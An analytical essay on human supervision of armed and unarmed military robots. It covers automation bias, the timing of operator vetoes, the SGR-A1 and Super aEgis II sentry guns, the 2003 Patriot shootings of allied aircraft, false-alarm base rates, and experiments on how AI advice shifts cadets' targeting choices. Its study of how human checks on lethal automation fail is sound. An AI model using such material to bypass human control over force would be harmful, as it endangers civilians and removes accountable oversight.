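An operator might supervise better with more agent transparency, which is how much a machine shows of its plan, reasons and uncertainty. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* describes an experiment that varied how much of its reasoning RoboLeader showed. Participants again guided a three-vehicle convoy and watched for threats, while communicating with headquarters. The agent's route suggestions were right only 66% of the time, and participants had to reject the wrong ones.

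A person who accepted every suggestion without reading it would also have been right 66% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of supervision in a task like this. A better measure is how many of the wrong suggestions people reject, because the human supervisor is there to catch them. Likewise, if nine out of ten proposed targets are lawful, a commander who approves all of them is right 90% of the time but does not prevent the unlawful attack.

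Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, found that greater effort could accompany more complacent behaviour. One possible reason is that people who struggle to interpret what the agent shows them eventually give up and accept its suggestion. If so, telling operators to try harder would not help much, and more explanation could make matters worse. This reason would also fit the triage experiment, in which hurried health professionals seldom read the software's explanations.

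Operators can also accept a wrong recommendation because they misunderstood something, not because they were complacent. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* used eye movements to try to tell the two apart. The difference affects both the remedy and the blame. If operators never looked at the evidence, they may need fewer robots or a reason to look. If they looked and misread it, the designer should change the display. A record that the operator pressed "accept" doesn't show that they agreed with the agent's reasons in either case.

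### What newer agents change

RoboLeader was simple by the standards of 2026. It drew detours around blocked streets, whereas current agents can interpret orders, rewrite whole plans and search video for threats. Current agents should need help less often, which raises the fan-out, so one person may now be able to supervise eight robots. The older experiments are still useful evidence about people, because human attention has not improved since then.

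Recent studies do little to test this. Bolarinwa and colleagues' 2025 simulation represented the human only by a set of assumptions. Soldiers in van Diggelen and colleagues' virtual rescue mission worried about their workload, which agrees with the Army's results, but they were giving opinions and were not under attack. The Pentagon's trial in June 2026 showed that commanders can reject a bad target submitted by a drone. It did not show whether they would notice a person no machine had flagged while they were handling requests for help from several robots.

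A modern agent could take over much of the local security task by watching the cameras itself, but the operator would then have one more machine to supervise. If the agent seldom missed anything, the crew would be safer than with a distracted human lookout. But the operator would have little reason to keep checking the street and would be poorly prepared to catch the rare miss. An experiment on this would have to include real misses near the vehicle and count how many the operator caught, not just ask operators whether they felt in control.

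### Putting the robots' requests in a queue

Software can also manage the operator's attention. Sycara describes experiments that treat the operator like a clerk and the robots like customers in a line. Operators searched for disaster victims through the robots' cameras and repaired robots that broke down. In the first experiment, some operators had no help, some had a panel listing every broken robot, and some had a queue that sent them to the robot that had waited longest.

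The panel worked best, the queue came next, and having no help was worst. The panel and the queue should have worked equally well, because all the faults took about the same time to fix. Operators benefited more from knowing which robots needed help than from being told which one to deal with. They may have used the panel to pick a robot that fitted in with what they were already doing.

In the second experiment, some faults took longer to fix than others. The researchers compared the alarm panel with a queue that put the longest-waiting robot first and a queue that put the quickest repair first. Operators repaired robots most promptly with the panel and the quickest-first queue, but they missed more victims and had a higher mental workload with the panel than with either queue.

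Putting the quickest job first would be a dangerous rule for the patrol, even though it was never significantly worse than the best alternative in this experiment. Suppose three requests arrive together: a stuck robot needs 10 seconds, a frozen camera needs 10 seconds, and a judgement about the person in the side street needs 40. Taking the quickest jobs first gives an average wait of 10 seconds, but the judgement starts last, after 20 seconds. Taking the judgement first triples the average wait to 30 seconds, but it is clearly the right order because the stuck robot can wait and the person may keep walking. If short requests keep arriving, a strict quickest-first queue might never reach the judgement.

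Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that late attention to a high-priority task can have catastrophic consequences. A queue on the patrol should therefore rank requests by who could be harmed and how soon. Someone has to set these moral priorities in advance, as they do for the weight on civilian exposure in a route planner. The software must also recognise that a request is urgent, which it won't do if it has classified the approaching person as background.

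Some researchers have gone further and proposed a "call centre", in which robots contact the operator only when they have a problem. In the Army Research Laboratory collection, Chen and Barnes object that robots would have to diagnose their own faults reliably, and that calls would surge during combat, so the system would fail when the operator needed it most. Better robots might solve the first problem, which also applies to the flagging pattern, but they would help less with the second, since an attack can create several real emergencies at once.

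Software can also reduce how much the operator has to look at. Sycara describes an image queue that replaced six 15-minute videos with ten still frames covering about 70% of the area, and operators made fewer errors with it. This suits a search for things that don't move. It would be risky for local security, because a still image of an empty street doesn't show who enters it a minute later.

### A veto that comes too late

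A person is 60 metres from the patrol's vehicle and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, so they will arrive in about 43 seconds. The operator needs 40 seconds to find the right camera, look at the bundle and decide, which is just enough time if they start immediately. If the operator spends the first 10 seconds dealing with a robot's detour, they will decide about seven seconds too late, even though they have done nothing wrong and the camera has worked perfectly.

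The outcome then depends on the default. If the gun fires unless the operator vetoes it, a civilian may die before the operator has formed an opinion. If the gun waits for approval, the civilian is safe, but an attacker would reach the crew. In both cases, the system would officially have human supervision over the use of force, but for those 43 seconds the operator would not be supervising it in any way that affected the person in the street.

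With a swarm, the operator can also act too early. Sycara describes simulations in which an immediate command split the group, so that only some of the robots reached the new goal, while a delayed command brought all of them there. In one case, 10 seconds was too soon and the best time was after about 21 seconds. An operator can hardly be expected to guess the right moment under fire. An order to stop shooting should therefore go directly to each weapon, without having to spread through the swarm, and work whenever it is given.

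An army deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy shouldn't count a veto as a safeguard if the operator can't use it in time. It also shouldn't rely on an average fan-out. The number of robots per operator has to be low enough for the worst minute the unit expects, when several alarms arrive together and someone is approaching the vehicle. For the patrol, that could mean giving local security to another soldier, or having the three unarmed robots stop and wait whenever a person comes within a set distance. Stopping the robots would slow the mission and might leave them exposed, but it would give the operator back the 10 seconds.

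Before it deploys the system, the army can test the crew by sending an actor with a bundle towards the vehicle while the robots are requesting help. It can record how often the crew reaches the right decision before the gun would have fired. If the crew usually decides too late, the army should reduce the number of robots or require approval before the gun fires.

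## When a guard robot should warn, wait or fire

Before shooting at a stranger, a human sentry would normally look more closely, call out, wait for an answer and give a warning. On the patrol, the crew has about 43 seconds for all of this. A guard robot can get through the same steps faster than a person, but the stranger still needs as long to understand and respond.

### From detection to lethal force

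Guarding a place against people usually involves seven steps, from detecting someone to using lethal force. Few robots have taken part in all seven. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, found only three models of robotic sentry gun: Israel's Sentry Tech and South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II.

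The SGR-A1, Sentry Tech and Super aEgis II recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a civilian from a soldier. The first two reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over the camera and loudspeaker and decides whether to fire. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to carry out the whole process by itself, including questioning and warning people. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. According to the company, all its customers were using that mode when SIPRI wrote.

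| Step | Who does it with these guns | The cost of rushing it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The machine | It may miss someone in poor light or behind cover |
| Classify | The machine finds a human shape, and the operator judges what the person is doing | The operator may take a bundle of firewood for a rifle |
| Challenge | The operator, though the Super aEgis II can do it | The person may not realise that the voice is addressing them |
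| Wait for a response | The operator | The person has no time to understand, put something down or turn round |
| Warn | The operator, though the Super aEgis II can do it | The person doesn't learn that force comes next |
| Use non-lethal means | A guard, if the post has any | The guard loses the last chance to stop a harmless person without killing them |
| Use lethal force | The operator | Nobody can correct an earlier mistake |

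The time available depends mostly on how far away the guard can detect a person. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect someone 3 kilometres away in daylight, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would take about 36 minutes to cover that distance. On the patrol, the person in the side street is only 60 metres away. If the guard waits ten seconds after the challenge and another ten after the warning, a person walking at the same speed will be 32 metres away before anyone tries non-lethal means.

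### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10,000 people approach a base in a year and 10 of them are hostile. A robot flags 95% of the hostile people and 2% of the rest. On average it raises 9.5 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so the probability that an alarm concerns an attacker is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 9{,}990 \times 0.02} = \frac{9.5}{209.3} \approx 4.5\%.$$

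More than 95% of the robot's alarms concern harmless people, even though it classifies 98% of all visitors correctly. Harmless people outnumber attackers by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the attackers do.

If the robot were allowed to shoot whenever it raised an alarm, it would shoot about 21 harmless people for every attacker. Under the law of war, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and an alarm that is wrong this often leaves a great deal of doubt.

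On the same figures, an operator would get about four alarms a week, with a real one every five or six weeks. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 95% of the time, but would let every attacker through. Few operators would do this deliberately, but after 40 or 50 false alarms, a quick glance starts to seem enough, especially when other robots also need attention.

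Even with better software, most alarms would be false unless the robot flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless people, a twentyfold improvement, while still catching 95% of attackers.

Challenging people is more promising because it adds new evidence. Suppose nine out of ten harmless people stop when a loudspeaker tells them to, and no attacker does. About 20 harmless people and 9.5 attackers are then still approaching, so 32% of those who fail the challenge are hostile, up from 4.5% before it. A guard who fired at all of them would still kill about two harmless people for every attacker. In a noisy street where half of the harmless people don't respond, only 9% of those still approaching would be hostile.

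Repeating the challenge may not help much either. Some harmless people don't respond to the first challenge because they are deaf, don't speak the language or are too frightened to think, and most of them won't respond to the second for the same reason. A flashing light or a barrier might work on some of them. Attackers can also stop when told to, then carry on once the guard has relaxed.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the robot is. If half of the people who approached were hostile, 98% of the same robot's alarms would be real. An army that tested the robot with equal numbers of actors playing attackers and civilians would get this figure, and could badly misjudge how reliable the alarms would be at the gate of a base in a town.

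### South Korea's SGR-A1

South Korea developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, where hostile visitors might be unusually common. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) writes that the gun can issue spoken warnings, recognise when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands, and hit a target 800 metres away. He also writes that Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the zone as an enemy.

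It is uncertain whether the gun could ever fire without an operator's command. Velez-Green thinks reliable reports suggest it could. He cites the head of Samsung's team, who said in 2007 that a human and not the robot should make the final decision to shoot, and infers that the robot was able to make that decision. The inference is weak, because an engineer could say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. He also cites a report for the US Navy's research office, several news organisations and Arkin.

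A Samsung spokesman denied in 2010 that the robots could fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012) could be expected to stress the gun's autonomy, but its photo caption says the gun can fire if a human gives the command. SIPRI also describes the gun as only alerting its operator. Velez-Green concedes that outsiders can't be sure, and adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could risk admitting to an automatic mode.

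Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 has been used. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted a plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ with sensors and armed robots, because the sensors failed to detect people trying to cross during a year-long test. Velez-Green dates the SGR-A1's first test in the zone to 2010 and says that several were reportedly in operation by 2015. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons from the zone, and that the army tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it. However, the headline of one article SIPRI cites for this places the guns on the DMZ. Neither SIPRI nor Velez-Green reports that an SGR-A1 has ever shot anyone, so we can learn little from its record about how an armed guard robot would behave.

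Velez-Green's moral argument is about guns that fire unless an operator stops them, however this particular gun worked. He argues that such a gun could prevent a war, because North Korea would be less likely to attack a border it could not overrun. If an operator had to approve each shot, several groups of attackers could overwhelm the operator, and a sniper could escape during the delay. He accepts that the sensors can't tell combatants from civilians, and that an operator might switch the gun off only after it had shot an innocent person. He would therefore allow such guns only where no civilians can go.

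That condition improves the base rate, and Velez-Green thinks the DMZ meets it. He writes that the zone is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians and most North Korean refugees have to go around it, through China, Laos and Thailand. But a few refugees may still try to cross, and South Korean soldiers work inside the zone. Bahk (2026), in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, reports that a North Korean land mine injured three of them on September 21, 2026. A gun that treated every human as an enemy might have fired on the wounded men or their rescuers. South Korea could switch off the guns before sending in its own troops, but it can't arrange this with a defecting North Korean soldier.

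### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Investigators have documented the US Army's Patriot air-defence system much more thoroughly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The system's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system won't fire until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

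The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shooting. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board.

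The query served as the challenge in the guard sequence. The Tornado did not answer because its transponder was broken, probably by a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The crew did not know they had failed to answer, just as a deaf person walking towards a sentry would not hear the challenge.

US Central Command blamed the transponder, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British inquiry agreed that it contributed but listed many other causes:

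- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could fit it.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
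- The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

The inquiry's account is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and someone had to decide what the crew should do when one did. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When interference between radars produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the order allowed the system to fire. A launcher fired at the false track, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18 instead. The safeguard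 failed because the officer either did not know what the command would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considers unwarranted.

Such mistakes were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Board found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack rather than a sky full of allied aircraft, and it recommended more operator involvement and control.

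More involvement only helps if the operators have the skills for it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Hawley, who warned about automatic mode in 1992, now thinks that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the crew's formal powers. The Army has since taught operators to question the system's classifications, but he says that similar incidents still occur in tests, especially when the tests depart from the script.

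Requiring permission for every shot created a different risk. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. In the weeks before, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. The new rule protected allied pilots but left troops on the ground much more exposed, and it was only luck that no more missiles came.

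### Unarmed guards

An unarmed robot can detect, challenge and warn, and leave any use of force to people. In an early US attempt at this, one guard could oversee hundreds of security robots. *Robot dogs on farms do a lot more than just guarding* (Hively, 2026) mentions newer four-legged robots at high-security sites such as the White House. *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Steinberg, 2026) describes one of the best-known models, the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, as carrying cameras, microphones and thermal and chemical sensors. People can steer it from a safe distance, for example into a room where an armed person may be waiting.

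A robot dog at a military base may have a job other than guarding. Robins Air Force Base in Georgia is adopting robot dogs and drones to inspect aircraft for repair (Kovac, 2026, *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes*). South Korea's army chief proposed in October 2026 that robots and drones take over dangerous missions in the DMZ. The commander of US forces there agreed that they could reduce the risk to soldiers but stressed that they need thorough testing. According to Bahk, the authorities are still studying how to use them safely, because one might accidentally cross the demarcation line. North Korea could treat that as an incursion even if the robot were unarmed.

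Unarmed robots can also get people killed by alerting armed guards. If a robot reports "hostile person at the north gate", the guards may arrive ready to shoot, although more than 95% of such reports would be wrong in the example above. A safer report would describe what the robot observed, such as "person carrying a long object has not answered two challenges in English". The guards would then know that the person might not have understood.

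Non-lethal weapons raise a similar problem. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell peaceful from violent protesters and to judge when force is appropriate and how much to use. This matters at the gate of a base, where a crowd may be angry without being dangerous. A robot that used tear gas on every alarm would kill fewer people than one with a gun, but it would still hurt about 21 harmless people for every attacker.

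### A guard with no life to lose

Samsung's spokesman promoted the SGR-A1 by saying that robots get neither lazy nor afraid of attackers, according to Stilwell's article for the military website We Are The Mighty. Arkin has used the same lack of fear in a moral argument for robots in general. A human sentry may fire at someone whose intentions are unclear because waiting could get the sentry killed. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait until the person's intentions are clear, even if it is sometimes destroyed.

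This seems right when only the robot is in danger. A Vision 60 costs about $160,000, and saving it doesn't justify killing a person who is probably harmless. If the enemy learned to walk up to an army's robots and smash them, that would be a reason to buy cheaper robots or put up a fence, not to shoot people who fail a challenge.

The argument is weaker when the robot is guarding soldiers, because their lives are at stake while it waits. To have time to wait, the patrol then has to challenge the person farther from the vehicle. If one of its unarmed robots drives up the side street and challenges the person 120 metres from the vehicle, the crew has about 86 seconds instead of 43. That is enough for the operator's 40-second judgement and two 20-second waits. A soldier could do the same job, but would be the first to die if the person had a bomb.

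Distance doesn't protect the crew from every threat. Someone with a rifle can fire at them from 120 metres, so sacrificing the robot doesn't help them unless the robot blocks the line of fire. A commander could plan for the crew to stay behind armour while the robot investigates, which would reduce the need for the robot to fire quickly.

Waiting also helps people who can't respond correctly to a challenge. The SGR-A1 reportedly recognises raised arms as surrender, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them, and a parent may be carrying a child. A frightened person may run, perhaps towards the vehicle because it looks like shelter. Human sentries also misjudge such cases, and fear makes their errors worse. A robot that waits gives the person more time to show their intentions, but only if its software doesn't treat each second of silence as further proof of hostility.

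### Can a machine act in self-defence?

Rules of engagement typically let soldiers fire when they reasonably believe that someone is about to attack them or their comrades. A robot has no life of its own to defend, but its use of force might still be justified to protect others, as a human bodyguard's can be. The soldiers on the patrol have a right to defend themselves, and they could argue that the robot's gun is only a faster way of exercising that right.

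The difficulty lies in the phrase "reasonably believe". People excuse a sentry who makes an honest mistake because the sentry had only seconds to decide and was afraid of dying. The engineers and officers who set a gun's firing threshold had months, were in no danger, and could have estimated how many harmless people the gun would shoot. An error rate they accepted in advance is much harder to excuse than a frightened soldier's mistake. So if a robot is to fire in defence of others at all, its rules should demand stronger evidence than a soldier's do.

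In the Tornado case, the crew that fired followed their self-defence rules, but the British inquiry concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. A rule that relies on a person's judgement gives little protection once that person has learned to trust the machine's label.

A guard robot has less reason to warn or wait when the target is an incoming munition. SIPRI describes active protection systems, which detect rockets and missiles fired at a vehicle and destroy them in flight. According to a calculation in one report it cites, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. A human veto would make such a system useless. A rocket also can't surrender or misunderstand a warning, so little is lost by firing without one,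 although the interception may still endanger bystanders. The US exemption for weapons that defend crewed vehicles likewise covers their use against munitions but not against people.

Velez-Green's mass-attack scenario is the hardest case for a rule that people must approve every shot at a person. If hundreds of soldiers are charging a position and firing, nearly everyone the gun detects is hostile, and defenders could die while waiting for an operator. A commander might reasonably permit automatic fire in a stated area for a few minutes, accepting that the gun may fail to detect someone's attempt to surrender. If one person is walking towards a vehicle in a town, the robot should instead challenge them, block their way if it can and keep reporting what it sees. The crew should decide whether to fire, even though an attacker may sometimes reach them before they decide.

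## How machine advice changes soldiers' moral choices

Even if only the crew can fire, machines can affect their decisions. On the patrol, the camera software might label the bundle as a rifle, or an agent might recommend opening fire, and the operator would be free to ignore either. Researchers in Belgium, Australia and the United States have tested how much such input changes officer cadets' choices, and their results seem to conflict.

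### Advice, labels, example and the sense of agency

In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that machines, like other people, can influence someone's ethical behaviour as role models, advisers, partners or delegates. Advice is the most obvious way to influence a soldier who keeps the final decision, because it names an action, such as firing or waiting. A label affects what the soldier believes before choosing an action. Someone who would never knowingly shoot an unarmed person may still do so if the machine mislabels what that person is holding as a rifle.

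Robots can also influence people by example. If three robots drive past an injured man, the operator may start to think that stopping for him isn't part of the patrol's job. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who worked with an industrial robot were more likely to favour the greater good over a fixed moral rule. The cadet experiments did not test the effect of a robot's example separately from its advice, so there is little evidence about how a robot's example affects soldiers.

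Machines may also weaken a soldier's sense of agency, the feeling that an action and its effects are one's own. An operator who fires on a machine's recommendation may feel that the shot was only partly theirs, and may take less care over it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related motive called "moral buffering", in which people may prefer to defer to a machine because they expect to feel less guilt if things go wrong.

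Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors it can cause. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong output, for example by firing at what the machine labels a rifle when the video shows firewood. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alert.

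The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Simply training soldiers to distrust machines could therefore also lead to civilian deaths.

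### Three months with a robot adviser

Most experiments on machine advice last less than an hour, which is too short for anyone to get used to a teammate. Tossell and colleagues instead studied 62 US cadets, averaging 19 years old, during a three-month course in military strategy. An assistant called SIEMA (Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant) helped them in a simulated command centre by gathering intelligence, checking targets and analysing threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 randomly chosen cadets, while a human filled the same role for the other 21.

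At the end of the course, the cadets had to choose whom to sacrifice in an imaginary war:

| Option | Soldiers who die | Civilians who die | Deaths in all (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None | 6 |
| 2 | Most | A minority | 6 |
| 3 | A balanced share | A balanced share | 5 |
| 4 | A minority | Most | 5 |
| 5 | None | All | 4 |

Each cadet first chose without advice. Their SIEMA then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the same SIEMA recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and they chose a third time. Tossell and colleagues call the first recommendation "utilitarian" because it judges an action by its total outcome.

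After the first message, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the median answer rose from 2 to 3. The robot had almost the same effect as the human, with 20 of 41 cadets (49%) changing their answer compared with 10 of 21 (48%). After the second message, 28 of those 30 changed again, and the median fell back to 2. Every cadet who changed at this stage moved towards fewer civilian deaths.

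Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as human advisers. That may be true, but the groups were too small to show it. The results are compatible with the robot being about 25 percentage points more persuasive than the human, or 25 points less.

They also write that nearly half of the 30 cadets adopted a lasting change, because 14 did not return to their original answer. But almost nobody kept the effect of the first message. In the whole group, only one cadet finished with an answer that sacrificed more civilians than their original one, while 19 finished with an answer that sacrificed fewer. So nearly all of those 14 had followed the second message past their original answer.

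Tossell and colleagues call the return towards civilian protection a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. The cadets may equally have followed whichever message came last. These explanations are hard to separate because the second message matched most cadets' initial leaning and no group received the two messages in the opposite order. Nor did any group answer three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again.

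It is also unclear whether the three months mattered. The advice arrived as text, and one cadet in the human group wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was".

The cadets' explanations suggest that people can't reliably report this kind of influence. Some in the robot group said they did not trust a computer's morals, and no more than 8% of explanations at either stage mentioned simply following the adviser. Most cadets gave their own reasons. After the first message, 49% of the robot group mentioned saving the most lives and 34% mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the figures were 22% and 59%. These reasons may be sincere, but they changed along with the advice, so an army couldn't tell just by asking its officers whether a machine had influenced them.

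The first message was also bad advice under the law of war. If "sacrifice" means deliberately attacking civilians, the principle of distinction forbids it, however many lives it saves. If the civilians die as a side effect, the principle of proportionality applies, and it doesn't let a commander simply choose the option with the fewest total deaths. About half of the cadets changed their answer after a recommendation that a competent legal adviser would have rejected.

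### Cadets as drone operators

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators over many rounds. A grid showed 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If the cadet attacked, the 10, 20 or 30 allies near the target had a 10% to 50% chance of dying, depending on their distance from it.

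The cadets had three levels of help. The lowest let them mark the danger area around the enemy. The next added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. At the highest level, a system recommended either attacking or holding fire, whichever would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. With 20 allies at a 30% risk, an attack would kill six on average, so the system recommended holding fire. With a 20% risk, an attack would kill four on average, so the system recommended attacking.

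In the difficult rounds, where an attack put allies at risk, the cadets attacked about 54% of the time, and the level of help made no significant difference. By the same arithmetic, attacking was better in seven of the 15 difficult cases, holding fire was better in seven, and one was a tie. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would therefore also have attacked about half the time, so the attack rate doesn't show that the cadets ignored the recommendations.

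The share of choices with the lowest expected losses is more informative. Across easy and difficult rounds, it was 95.8% with recommendations, 92.6% with the risk scale and 94.1% with the basic aid. Only the difference between the recommendations and the risk scale was significant. Even this difference is weak evidence of moral influence, because following the system meant calculating correctly. In addition, the people at risk were allied soldiers, so the cadets never had to weigh an enemy against civilians.

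In a later experiment by the same team, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against collateral damage. They made some decisions alone, some with an "aggressive" AI and some with a "conservative" one. The AIs' input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds. This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment gave that cadets responded to the adviser as well as to the facts, because two advisers with opposite leanings can't both be right about the same case.

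### Feeling less responsible

The Belgian team measured the sense of agency in two ways. For the explicit measure, people rate how responsible they feel for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The implicit measure relies on "intentional binding", the finding that the delay between an action and its effect seems shorter to people who acted intentionally. In the grid experiment, a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the cadet confirmed a choice, and the cadet estimated the delay. The team took a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

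The explicit ratings fell as the machine did more, averaging 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations. The drop from 72 to 59 was not statistically significant by itself. In the 2025 experiment, cadets felt less responsible with both AIs, including the conservative one. Even a machine that recommends restraint may make soldiers feel less responsible.

The implicit results are harder to interpret. In the grid experiment, machine help had no significant effect on the time estimates. The cadets judged the delay to be about 381 milliseconds in difficult rounds and 353 in easy ones. This would mean that moral difficulty weakened their sense of agency, but the 2025 experiment found the opposite effect.

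Other researchers also doubt the method. *The sense of agency in near and far space* notes increasing challenges to intentional binding as a measure of agency, and *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* calls the reliability of time estimates unclear. The explicit ratings seem more useful for now, although people may report what they think they ought to feel.

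A soldier might be right to feel less than fully responsible if a machine supplied half the reasoning, so a lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake. But people who feel less responsible may check the machine's advice less carefully. Neither experiment tested whether the cadets with lower ratings also made worse decisions.

### Four seconds to decide

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a drone attack, with and without AI recommendations. The scenarios included civilians and infrastructure.

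Participants' sense of responsibility averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it. It averaged 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had fifteen. These differences are small on a 200-point scale. Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance on machines. But those ratings combine rounds with and without the AI, so people may feel less responsible for any rushed decision. Participants also saw the outcome of each decision before rating their responsibility, which may have affected their ratings.

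*Split-Second Decisions* describes a more direct test, in which some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a bad choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially when rushed, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. For the patrol, this suggests that giving the operator more time would not by itself eliminate automation bias, though it would still help them see what the person is carrying.

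The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* explains how the team chose its moral scenarios. Five officers sorted 128 situations and judged 55 morally demanding. Five other officers said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the team kept 15 in which at least one said yes. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of hesitation, but it could also mean that most officers thought holding fire was clearly right. If so, an AI that recommended attacking was often recommending a mistake rather than taking one side of a dilemma.

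### Labels that made no difference

The Australian experiments of 2024 found no significant effect of machine input. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner who protects colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon from 500 metres away. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a rifle or a camera in one series, a gun or a phone in the other). The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label, in imitation of software that identifies objects in video. Each trainee saw 12 of the 24 clips.

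The first 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the objects were too easy to recognise, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The labels still had no significant effect. According to the researchers' statistical model, replacing a wrong label with a correct one raised or lowered the chance of a correct decision about an armed stranger by less than five percentage points.

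The result for the blurred footage is uncertain. In the series with the rifle and the camera, the model estimated the probability of a correct decision about an armed stranger at 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. This difference is large, but with only 27 trainees the researchers could not distinguish it from chance.

The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more than the label. When a stranger in military clothing held an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle, trainees' estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% to 32% in clear footage and from 87% to 20% in blurred footage. Most trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera. By the same estimates, a correct label would barely have helped.

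Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. They report that in clear footage, the trainees chose correctly 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. But these percentages fit the rest of their data only if they mean that 96% of the decisions to hold fire were right and 69% of the decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots hit someone with a camera or a phone, and the trainees were too quick to fire.

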